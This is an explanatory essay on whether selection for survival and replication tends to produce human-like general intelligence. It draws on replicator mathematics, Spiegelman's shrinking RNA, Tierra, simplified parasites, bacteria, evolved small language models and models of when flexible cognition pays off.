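# Does selection for survival and replication produce human-like general intelligence?

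## What the question asks

Natural selection is the change that occurs when things vary, pass on their variations, and leave different numbers of descendants because of those variations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and biologists use it to explain how eyes and wings came to exist without a designer. It also shaped the human mind, through an unplanned lineage that ran from single cells to people who do algebra and tell jokes.

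Biologists, astronomers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about the separate question of whether to expect a similar result wherever things copy themselves and compete to persist, including on other planets or inside computers. Part of the disagreement comes from ambiguous wording. In ordinary talk, people blur the distinctions between "fitness", "survival" and "intelligence", and "evolution produces intelligence" can mean at least four different things.

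### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry sets out. Members of a population differ in body or behaviour, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, escape starvation and raise more pups, which also have long legs. After enough generations, long legs become the norm. The conditions do not require improvement in any general sense, and the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* stresses that the process works through local, short-term advantage, without foresight.

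The simplest mathematical model of this goes by the name of the replicator dynamics. Let a fraction *p* of an asexual population belong to type A and the rest to type B, and let the two types leave *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> offspring on average. If every offspring is an exact copy of its parent, the share of A in the next generation is

*p′* = *pW*<sub>A</sub> / (*pW*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>B</sub>).

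If one in every hundred individuals is an A and the rest are B's, and each A has ten per cent more offspring than each B, A's will make up more than half of the population after 49 generations. The formula contains only shares and offspring numbers, so sharper claws or a better memory affect the outcome only if they change the number of offspring.

Lewontin held that his three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection, meaning that it never occurs without them and always occurs when they hold. Strictly speaking, they are not quite sufficient even for change. Suppose two large creatures leave three offspring, two large and one small, while two small creatures leave one small offspring. Size varies and is imperfectly inherited, and the large creatures reproduce more, yet the next generation again has two of each size. Such exceptions matter little in practice.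 The more important limitation is that the conditions don't determine what kind of change occurs.

Fitness is the expected number of viable descendants in a given environment, where "expected" means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, whichever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry explains that many philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. Averages alone do not fully capture fitness, because variation also affects growth. A type that leaves two offspring every year has four descendants after two years, while a type that alternates between one and three has only three, although both average two offspring a year.

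The words "in a given environment" matter in that definition because the same trait can raise fitness in one place and lower it in another. Long-legged wolves do better where they have to chase their prey. On an island where the same wolves live on carrion and stranded fish, long legs bring in no extra food but still take food to grow, so short-legged wolves may raise more pups. High fitness in one environment therefore doesn't make a wolf better in general.

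### Copying, lasting and thinking

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, such as a gene, a virus or a self-copying program. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who made the term famous, defined it more loosely, so that a page on a photocopier would qualify. He used "active replicator" for things that influence their own chances of being copied. Only active replicators matter for selection.

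Self-preservation is behaviour or structure that keeps a system in existence, whether or not the system is aware of it. Examples include a tortoise's shell and a cell's repair of its own DNA. Self-preservation usually goes along with replication, since most organisms have to survive for a while before they can reproduce, but not always. A mule looks after itself but hardly ever has offspring, and a Pacific salmon uses up its body's reserves to spawn once, then dies. When survival and replication conflict, the number of descendants determines which traits spread.

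Intelligence is different from success at survival, and treating survival as a sign of intelligence gives odd results. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) describes intelligence as crucial to a species' survival and measures it by how few failures a solver needs before it finds a solution. Bacteria survive very well by a nearly opposite method, in which huge numbers fail and a few succeed. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) considered how to test animals and noted that if the number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might turn out to be the most intelligent life on Earth.

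### Three abilities under one name

Human-like general intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of new problems, reason abstractly and understand language, at about the human level. "Human-like" refers to what a creature can do, not to its body. The astronomer Carl Sagan insisted on this in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Earlier writers had argued that extraterrestrial intelligence was out of the question because nothing very like a human being would evolve twice. Sagan required only that the creatures be able to build and operate radio telescopes.

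That test suits people who listen for signals from space, but it is too strict as a test of general intelligence. Sagan's opponent in the exchange, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, counted at least twenty civilisations in the last 10,000 years, only one of which learned to send signals into space. The Sumerians never did, but they had general intelligence. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that "intelligence" has no standard definition. Some disputes about how likely intelligence is are partly disputes about which achievement to count.

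Legg and Hutter offer the most careful definition of intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. They collected psychologists' descriptions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Roughly, in the formal version, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions, and its total reward measures how well it does there. The measure then adds up the agent's scores across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. An agent that does superbly in one complicated environment and badly everywhere else gets a low total. Speed also matters, because trial and error on a vast scale, which is a fair description of natural selection, will eventually solve many hard problems with little intelligence.

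Fitness concerns one outcome, leaving descendants, in one environment, while general intelligence concerns many goals in many environments. A lineage can therefore become much fitter without becoming any more generally intelligent, unless general ability leads to more descendants in its environment.

Herbert Roitblat argues in the TechTalks essay *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that a general intelligence must handle many types of problem and work out for itself how to represent each one. He objects to measuring generality by the number of problems a system solves. A program that plays chess, go and shogi has solved three problems of one type, all in a format its programmers designed beforehand.

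Abstract reasoning is the ability to work with patterns and relations independently of the particular things that show them. Psychologists test it without words in Raven's progressive matrices, where the subject sees a short sequence of simple shapes and picks the one that best continues it. Testers favour this test where differences of language or culture might distort the scores. Understanding language is a separate ability, and Legg and Hutter do not assume that an agent has it. They steer the agent with rewards, as one trains an animal, because nobody can count on an arbitrary machine to follow instructions.

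In people these abilities go together to a fair degree. Scores on tests of reasoning, language and spatial thinking correlate positively, which the psychologist Charles Spearman took as the sign of one underlying factor, *g*. Louis Thurstone preferred seven primary abilities, and the debate has never quite ended. But the correlation holds within a single species, whose members all have brains built on much the same plan, so it doesn't show whether skill at new problems would bring abstract thought or speech with it in another lineage. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, treats humans as a sample of one and warns that traits humans merely happen to have are easy to mistake for requirements of any general intelligence. Even if AI systems now count as generally intelligent, humans are the only case that evolved.

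### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that natural selection produces human-like general intelligence may mean any of the following:

1. Selection can produce it.
2. Selection tends to produce it.
3. Selection produces it only in certain environments.
4. Selection produces it without a designer's help.

Humans show that selection *can* produce human-like general intelligence, but this one case doesn't show how likely that outcome was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman treat the first point as well established and focus on what people infer from it.

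The claim that selection *tends* to produce intelligence is about a rate, which depends on whether we count species, as Mayr did, or planets, as others do. A pessimist who counts species and an optimist who counts planets can both be right, because selection might produce a reasoning species only once in many billions of species and still do so on nearly every planet where life lasts long enough. The best evidence would be a second, independent origin of intelligence somewhere else, or many separate runs of an artificial world rich enough to make that outcome possible.

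Humanity's existence is much weaker evidence than one would think that evolution tends to produce human-like intelligence, because only places where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask how likely it was. This bias is called an observer selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life get there. In the other, the path is so broken that only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In either case, observers would see a history that led to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the point and adds that the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants are not subject to this bias, since human observers would exist whether or not those animals had become clever.

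The claim about *certain environments* is that human-like general intelligence evolves only in surroundings of the right sort. Testing it means comparing lineages or experiments in which flexible thinking increased with others in which it did not, and asking what differed between them. A single lineage that reached general intelligence without the supposed condition would refute the claim. The comparison is difficult because humans are the only case of intelligence at this level, so every feature of our ancestors' surroundings accompanied the one success, including the irrelevant ones. Other animals with lesser degrees of intelligence provide more cases to compare. The claim is also compatible with a tendency for selection to produce intelligence. If the right environment occurs on most planets with life, selection could depend on it and still produce intelligence regularly.

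The claim that selection for survival and replication is enough to produce human-like general intelligence is a claim of sufficiency, so a case of such selection without that intelligence counts against it. Bacteria have met Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection for more than three billion years, and no bacterium reasons. A defender can reply that selection suffices given a rich enough environment and enough time. This is more plausible but much harder to test, because a defender can blame any failure on too little of either. Whether selection is necessary is a separate question. If engineers built a general intelligence without selection, that would show that selection is unnecessary but leave open whether it is ever sufficient.

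On Earth, evolution had no *designer*. In a computer experiment, the experimenter always supplies something, so we have to list what was supplied before the result can bear on this claim. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the programmer writes a scoring rule, and the computer keeps the high scorers and varies them. That is artificial selection, the same in principle as dog breeding. When programs copy themselves, nobody scores them, and those that last longer or copy faster become common. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes the same distinction, stating that without self-replication, someone has to design the selection by hand.

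Even self-copying programs run in an environment whose dangers and resources a person chose. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build an environment to reward abstract reasoning. If that worked, it would be strong evidence that selection can produce intelligence but weak evidence that it does so without such help.

Researchers disagree about whether to expect intelligence. The evolutionary biologist Simon Conway Morris leans furthest towards yes, calling it "almost guaranteed" in the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, and Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, also lean towards yes for machines. Mayr leaned firmly towards no, as does *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, and Roitblat doubts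 the claim for machines. Sagan thought there might be many routes to intelligence. Mills and colleagues think it is more likely than pessimists claim but don't call it inevitable, and Shulman and Bostrom leave the odds open.

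## Why a replicator can do without intelligence

The simplest reason to doubt that selection produces intelligence needs little more than the definition of fitness. It goes in three steps:

1. Selection favours whatever leaves more viable copies of itself in the environment at hand.
2. In many environments a simple mechanism does this as well as a clever one, or better.
3. So selection for replication, as such, does not favour intelligence.

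Someone who accepts all three can still think that selection sometimes favours clever replicators, because the words "as such" limit the conclusion to copying and competing alone, without assuming anything about the surroundings.

Under the replicator dynamics, a cleverer type can lose to a simpler one even if it finds more food. Suppose that an animal with flexible behaviour, which it adapts to circumstances through sensing, learning or reasoning, finds 20 per cent more food than a rival with fixed responses. Its larger nervous system also uses energy, so each of its offspring takes 25 per cent more food to raise. It then leaves 1.2/1.25 = 0.96 times as many offspring as the rival. Starting from half the population, the flexible type falls below 12 per cent in 50 generations. If we swap the two percentages, it rises to about 88 per cent instead.

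### Fast copies and viable copies

Almost by definition, selection favours whatever leaves more viable copies, but the word "viable" matters. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, evolved very small relatives of the neural networks behind chatbots, each of which wrote out the instructions for training its successor. In one run he chose parents only by how little computing their training took. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained at all filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

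In his main experiment, Hintze gave every model the same amount of computation. A model that used little of it for training could use the rest to produce offspring, but offspring that failed to develop left no descendants. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent.

Selection also favours useful traits only on average. A standard result in population genetics is that a single new mutant with a small advantage *s* has a chance of roughly 2*s* of spreading through a large population. The line of a mutant with one per cent more offspring than its rivals therefore dies out about 98 times in 100, because of bad luck in the first few generations. A slightly cleverer animal's line could die out in the same way, even where cleverness is an advantage.

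The claim that simple mechanisms often do as well as clever ones needs evidence from actual replicators.

### The RNA that lost its genes

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, observed a replicator evolving outside any living cell. They took RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. They let it multiply for 20 minutes, then moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times, cutting the time in stages to five minutes, which favored the molecules that finished copying first.

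After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the molecules had lost 83 per cent of their original length and were copied 15 times as fast. Their shorter length made copying about six times as fast. The enzyme also added building blocks 2.6 times as fast when copying the short molecule, which brings the total to roughly 15.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about how many nucleotides, the units of an RNA chain, the molecule had at the start and end. Mills and colleagues gave the final molecule's weight as about 170,000 daltons, or roughly 500 nucleotides. The Linda Hall Library says the RNA shrank from 4,200 nucleotides to about 700, and the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* describes a variant that shrank from 3,300 to 470. *Viruses and Evolution* puts the start at 4,217 and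 the end at 218. That 95 per cent loss doesn't fit the 1967 measurements, and the 218 probably belongs to a smaller variant that the laboratory isolated later. A final length of 500 to 700 nucleotides is the safest estimate.

The missing stretch included every gene the virus had. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises. Genes for a protein coat or for the enzyme gave no advantage in a tube where the experimenters supplied the enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA was not strictly copying itself, because it relied on the supplied enzyme.

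The test tube was about as easy an environment as a replicator could have, and other versions of the experiment were harsher. When Spiegelman's group added ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to it. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a more recent system in which the experimenters supply the general machinery for making proteins but not the finished enzyme that copies RNA. The RNA has to carry a gene for an essential part of that enzyme. RNAs without a working copy of the gene still appear spontaneously, and they can replicate for a time by using the enzyme that other RNAs encode.

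According to the National Library of Medicine, Spiegelman thought that long before there were cells, selection could also have made such molecules longer and more complex where that solved a problem.

### Short programs and long ones in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Short programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody had to choose which ones succeeded. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner. Random changes to the code supplied the variation. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, but self-copying programs have arisen from random code in other systems.

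Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a Tierra run. One kind arose when a single change turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor's code into the marker for its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its child lacked the copying routine. Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could run one another's code, so the child reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine. It multiplied faster than its hosts because it was shorter. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could not find a copying routine within reach and died off, and the hosts recovered.

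Later programs exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran the code of one of these "hyper-parasites", the code loaded the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, and from then on the parasite copied the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, followed by cheats of 27 instructions that exploited them. Each trick was a fixed sequence of instructions that had spread because it worked, and no program learned anything during its life.

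Tierra is well known for evolving shorter and shorter programs. In Ray's follow-up *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995), the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions. But the shrinking depended on the rules for sharing processor time. Ray explained in *Complex Structures* (1995) that equal shares strongly favour small programs, which have less to copy. When he made the shares proportional to length, so that size brought neither gain nor loss in processor time, populations stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. In a run that rewarded size, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

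Even under pressure to shrink, programs sometimes benefited from a little extra complexity. In a version of Tierra whose ancestor had 82 instructions, one population settled at 43 instructions while others shrank to 23. The longer program repeated the copying step three times in each pass of its loop, a technique called unrolling, so it used fewer cycles per instruction copied (3.33, compared with about 5 for the shortest programs and 8.39 for the ancestor). But it had more instructions to copy, so it still needed 143 cycles to reproduce, compared with 95 for a 24-instruction program from another run.

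So Tierra is a counterexample to the idea that selection always simplifies. It is not evidence that selection builds minds, but Ray had not put much in Tierra for a mind to work on. Memory was uniform and processor time arrived regularly, so other programs were the only complicated part of the environment. By Ray's account, much of the evolution consisted of programs coming to exploit one another.

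### Animals with fewer nerve cells, and bacteria with none

Some animals have less nervous tissue than their ancestors had. Myxozoans are microscopic parasites, many of them in fish, and they belong to the same group as jellyfish. *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm* lists gut, nerve cells and sensory cells among the features they have lost. Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015), in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*, knew of only two complete losses of a nervous system, one in myxozoans and the other in adult rhizocephalan barnacles, which parasitize other crustaceans.

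Parasitism has evolved more than 200 times in animals, according to Herlyn, Hembrom and colleagues (2025) in *Substantial Hierarchical Reductions of Genetic and Morphological Traits*. They studied thorny-headed worms, which live inside other animals and have become much simpler. These worms have no gut, and they lack about half of a standard set of core animal genes and some 85 per cent of the expected families of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. Most parasites still keep some nerve cells, presumably because they have to reach a host, hold on and mate.

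Other candidates for the loss of a nervous system are uncertain. Dicyemids, parasites of octopuses and their relatives, have adult bodies of only about 30 cells and a genome that Lu, Kanda and colleagues (2019), in *Dicyemid Mesozoans*, put at 5,012 protein-coding genes. *Dicyemida and Orthonectida* reports that dicyemids still have genes for receptors and ion channels that often serve nerves and muscles, and calls for re-examining the long-held assumption that they lost both tissues altogether. Sponges have no nerve cells either. Whether their ancestors did depends partly on which animal group branched off first, and Jékely and colleagues considered that unsettled. Parasites also do not lose everything evenly. Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*, point to gene families that have expanded in some parasites with very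 simple bodies.

Partial reduction is more common and also occurs outside parasites. *Oikopleura*, a small free-swimming sea animal distantly related to vertebrates, has about 130 neurons, while a zebrafish larva has around 100,000. *Behavioral ontogeny in a pelagic tunicate reveals developmental maturation and context-dependent modulation* describes its behaviour as remarkably rich despite this, and adds that nervous systems have also shrunk in rotifers, tardigrades and nematodes, often along with the body. The usual explanation, which *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy* gives for the olm, a blind cave salamander, is that lineages lose a trait when the burden of maintaining it outweighs the benefit.

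These animals show that selection doesn't preserve the traits needed for flexible behaviour when a host or a narrow way of life has removed the need for it. They are not examples of lost intelligence, because as far as anyone knows none of them had an intelligent ancestor.

Bacteria are stronger evidence because most of them live without a host. *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. A short chemical memory lets it detect whether the concentration of food has risen over the last few seconds. If it has, the cell tumbles less often, so on average it ends up near the food. When conditions change too much for such responses, a large population may still adapt through mutation. *E. coli* makes a copying error in roughly one genome per thousand, so a billion cells produce about a million new mutants every generation, and one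 of them may happen to suit the new conditions. By common estimates, the world's bacteria contain around thirty times as much carbon as all its animals.

Bacteria also lose abilities they don't use. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks with glucose as the sugar. Within 2,000 generations all twelve had lost the ability to live on ribose, another sugar, and the loss itself made them grow slightly faster.

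### Evolved language models

Most of the replicators above had little intelligence to lose. Language models are a stronger test because their architecture can support abilities far beyond copying. Hintze followed three separate lineages of his small models for up to 300 steps. At each step he compared several offspring and made the best one the next parent.

In one lineage he selected for copying accurately with little computation. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion. Along the way the model lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate each piece of text to what came before. Attention is central to what large language models can do, but to reproduce one fixed text, a model needs only a table of which character belongs at which position. The lineage also carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce, which it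 copied but never used. Two deletions helped cut the story from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, and the remaining words slowly became corrupted.

A second lineage, also selected for efficient and accurate copying, carried 100 questions with their answers. The ancestor could answer all of them, but knowing the answers did not affect which offspring Hintze kept. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. No useful mutation appeared in this lineage, so its knowledge eroded through copying errors rather than selection for efficiency.

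Hintze chose offspring in the third lineage by their score on a small game in which a paddle has to catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. The paddle's sensors have a blind spot, so the controller has to remember what it saw a moment ago. A random controller scores about 0.47 out of 1, and the best one without memory scores 0.775. The lineage passed 0.775 within 8 steps and played perfectly at step 107. When Hintze switched off the controller's memory, the score dropped to 0.5. Selection in this lineage ignored copying efficiency, so an early mutation that halved it carried no penalty.

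Each lineage improved only at what Hintze selected for, or did not improve at all, and the rest drifted. That fits the three-step argument well, but the experiment is small. The networks had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and each result comes from a single lineage, so chance may have shaped the details. The game controller was a table of 64 entries, and it evolved no faster than the same table in a simulation without a language model. Selecting by game score is also artificial selection. None of the three setups rewarded general ability, so we can't infer from them what a richer environment would have produced.

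Hintze also let models pass on their internal weights directly, with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out. In twelve others, a mutation disabled the line of code that did the mutating. Models with this mutation had no defective offspring and took over their populations, which could then no longer evolve. Selection can therefore favor copying so accurate that it prevents intelligence from evolving.

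### How far the conclusion reaches

The evidence supports the claim that simple mechanisms often suffice, but in some cases something else has already done the difficult part. Spiegelman supplied his RNA with an enzyme, Tierra supplied its programs with a working computer, and a parasite's host finds the food. Bacteria succeed without such help, but they adapt by producing many mutants, which requires enormous populations and short generations. Elephants are too few and reproduce too slowly to adapt to a drought this way.

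Simple replicators succeed in many environments, but that doesn't make intelligence a handicap in all of them. A planet has many niches, the parts of an environment that support particular kinds of organism, and perhaps only one of them has to favor general intelligence for it to evolve there. The three steps also compare simple and clever replicators as though they competed for the same niche, but a clever variant might live where a simple one cannot.

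The argument therefore refutes the claim that selection is sufficient for intelligence in every environment, but not the claim that selection tends to produce it.

### Complexity that rises without being favoured

One objection is that selection doesn't have to favour intelligence everywhere, because evolution will reach it by chance. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunk man staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. He steps left and right at random, but he can't go through the wall, so sooner or later he falls into the gutter. The wall is the minimum complexity a living thing can have, and life began close to it. Lineages that vary at random from there can't get much simpler, but some will get more complex, so the greatest complexity reached so far rises.

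Lineages can become more complex without selection for complexity. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum complexity, and at each step each one becomes one unit more or less complex with equal odds, except that none can go below the minimum. After 100 steps, the typical lineage is about 7 units above the minimum and the most complex one is about 34 above it. After 10,000 steps, the figures are about 67 and 340.

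The biologist Daniel McShea called such a trend passive, in contrast to a driven one, in which increases are more likely than decreases. He proposed that in a driven trend the minimum should tend to rise along with the maximum, and increases from ancestor to descendant should outnumber decreases. The survival of bacteria shows that the minimum for life as a whole has hardly moved. That fits a passive trend, though it doesn't rule out a drive in some branches. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* notes that among worms, arthropods and molluscs a few lineages evolved much more complex nervous systems while most stayed close to their simpler ancestors. Either random wandering or selection for flexible behaviour in a few niches would produce that pattern. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* adds that lineages can also become simpler,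 and that there seems to be no reason to exempt cognition.

Gould's point is a good reply to the argument that nothing more complicated than bacteria should exist because bacteria do so well, but it is a much weaker reason to expect intelligence. Gould thought that a replay of life's history would be very unlikely to produce anything like us. The calculation also treats complexity as a single quantity that is as likely to go up as down. That may be reasonable for the number of parts in a body, but a random change is far more likely to damage a working brain than to improve it. Without selection to remove the damage, functions decay, as the answers in Hintze's second lineage did. Random wandering could produce bigger bodies and more kinds of cell, but building a reasoning brain from them and keeping it working would require selection for something the brain did along the way.

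### Persisting and modelling the world

A more theoretical objection is that anything that persists must already contain a model of its surroundings, so that selection for survival is selection for knowledge. Its best-known source is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. Friston's claim is that any system that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and stays within such a range, will behave as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy:

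*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x*|*s*)].

Here *s* stands for the signals that cross the system's boundary, and *x* for the state of the world outside. The first term is "surprise", which is large when the signals are improbable for a system of that kind. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far *q*, the estimate of the outside world given by the system's internal state, is from the best estimate the signals allow. So a system with low free energy rarely meets surprising conditions, and its internal state tracks the world outside. On this view, any replicator that lasts already models its surroundings, and one that models them better should last longer.

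If Friston is right, "model" means only that something inside the system varies reliably with something outside. The metal strip in an old thermostat meets that standard because it bends with the temperature of the room. The chemical memory of *E. coli* meets it too. If fixed structures also count, even Spiegelman's shortened RNA qualifies, because its structure reflected the shape that the copying enzyme recognises. None of them can apply this information to a new kind of problem, which Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires.

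Minimising free energy doesn't favour elaborate models either. *F* can also be written as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is the distance between the system's estimate and what it assumed before receiving any signals. Extra detail lowers free energy only if it helps the system predict the signals it receives. A crude model may therefore be best for a creature that receives few, regular signals.

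Critics of the principle asked why animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to them. Friston and his colleagues replied that a dark room would be very surprising to an animal whose normal life includes food and company. The reply is fair, but it implies that how much modelling an animal needs depends on what kind of animal it is, and evolution can change that. Myxozoans live inside other animals, an environment fairly similar to a dark room with food, and they have lost the nerve cells and sense organs their ancestors had.

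## When selection favours flexible behaviour

Myxozoans could lose their nerve cells because they live inside fish, where they rarely need to change their behaviour. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Naturalism and teleology*, explained minds as a response to conditions that keep changing. His environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism cope with complex surroundings.

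Godfrey-Smith calls an environment complex if it has many different states, and simple if it is the same throughout. A function is an effect that explains why something exists, usually because selection favoured it. Cognition covers abilities such as perception, memory and decision-making. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that Godfrey-Smith claims only that varied surroundings are necessary for cognition, not that they always produce it.

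Godfrey-Smith sets two conditions for cognition to be useful. Something that affects the organism's wellbeing must vary, and it must be stably connected to something the organism can observe. For example, a toad gains from telling wasps from flies only if it meets both and they reliably look different. Hoverflies make stripes a less useful cue because they are harmless but striped like wasps.

Even where both conditions hold, the organism may not need a complicated mind. Seth borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach that swerves away from each clump of sand. The ant's path looks intricate because of the beach, and the ant needs only one rule. Bacteria cope with variety without nerve cells. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex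 its surroundings are.

### A model with two states

Godfrey-Smith worked out mathematically when flexibility is advantageous. In the chapter *Adaptive plasticity* he counted only the losses from wrong decisions, and in *The signal detection model* he also counted the resources used by the machinery that makes flexibility possible. A much simpler model shows the main idea.

Suppose that a bird eats insects that are on the leaves on some days and under the bark on others. The leaf days are the common ones and occur with probability *p*. Looking in the right place earns the bird *V*, and looking in the wrong place earns nothing. A bird that always searches the leaves earns *pV* a day on average. A flexible bird looks for signs of where the insects are, gets it right with probability *q*, and pays a cost *c* for the eyes and brain this takes. It earns *qV* − *c*, so it does better only if

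(*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*.

Let *V* = 10, *q* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, so that the flexible bird earns 8.5 on average, however many days are leaf days. If 90 per cent are leaf days, the fixed bird earns 9 and does better, even though the flexible bird chooses correctly more often. If only 60 per cent are leaf days, the fixed bird earns 6 and does worse. The two do equally well at 85 per cent.

The flexible bird's advantage at 60 per cent disappears if any one of the other numbers changes enough. If the right choice is worth only 1 instead of 10, the variation hardly matters, and the bird gains 0.35 from flexibility but loses 1 to its brain's upkeep. If the signs are so poor that the bird is right only 65 per cent of the time, it gains 0.5 and still loses 1. If the upkeep is 4, it exceeds the 3.5 that even excellent information provides. Selection therefore favours flexibility only when variation matters,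 the animal can detect it, and the benefit is greater than the upkeep.

The formula averages over many days in one life, so it understates the value of flexibility when conditions last longer. If the insects stay in one place for a whole generation at a time, a population of fixed birds dies out the first time the insects move under the bark, however rarely that happens. In a large flexible population, about 95 per cent of the birds find the insects in every generation.

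The model also treats both mistakes as equally bad, though they seldom are. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) considers a jellyfish that can either drift or swim away from possible predators. One that can't feel predators can still protect itself by always swimming, but this wastes energy. In one example, a predator is present a quarter of the time. Fleeing from it earns 40 and failing to flee earns nothing. When there is no predator, drifting earns 7 and fleeing earns 0.33. A jellyfish that always flees earns about 10.2 on average.

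A crude sense of touch lowers the jellyfish's payoff by 1.2. If the jellyfish treats missed predators and false alarms as equally bad, it notices 73 per cent of predators, flees 27 per cent of the time when there is no predator, and has a payoff of only 9.9. If it flees at fainter touches, it notices 88 per cent of predators but has false alarms 49 per cent of the time. It then makes more mistakes overall, but its payoff rises to 10.4, which is higher than that of the jellyfish that always flees. Turner and colleagues conclude that poor senses may be less of an obstacle to the first steps towards cognition than earlier theory suggested, because a suitable bias can make up for them.

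They also found that the same environmental change can have opposite effects on different lineages. When predators become deadlier, always fleeing becomes a better strategy, but good senses also become more useful because missing a predator is more dangerous. In their model, populations with good senses evolved better ones, while populations with poor senses lost them. So a lineage that is already fairly clever is more likely to stay clever and become cleverer.

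### What flexibility costs

The cost *c* is large for humans. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the adult brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy at rest. That share is about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes and 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals. In human newborns it is roughly 87 per cent, and in five-year-olds 44 per cent. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* attributes the high human share to the number of neurons, since a brain's energy use rises in proportion to that number.

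Large brains also slow the body's growth. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* describes how the human brain grows fast in infancy at the expense of the body, which grows slowly for years afterwards. It also cites an estimate that an ape mother without help could not feed her young well enough if her species' brains weighed more than about 700 grams. Modern human brains weigh roughly twice that.

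Learning also takes time. Suppose a learner earns 5 from each of its first 20 decisions, while it is still making mistakes, and 8.5 from each one after that. A rival with a fixed response earns 7 every time. The learner falls 40 behind, then gains 1.5 per decision, so it comes out ahead only if it lives to make at least 47 decisions of this kind. An insect that lives for a few days may never make that many.

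Many octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live briefly and die after breeding once, yet their brains are among the largest of any invertebrates for their body size, as Basava, Bendixen and colleagues note in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026). The paper tests a mathematical model in which a solitary animal that learns by trial and error can explore only briefly and must start using what it knows early.

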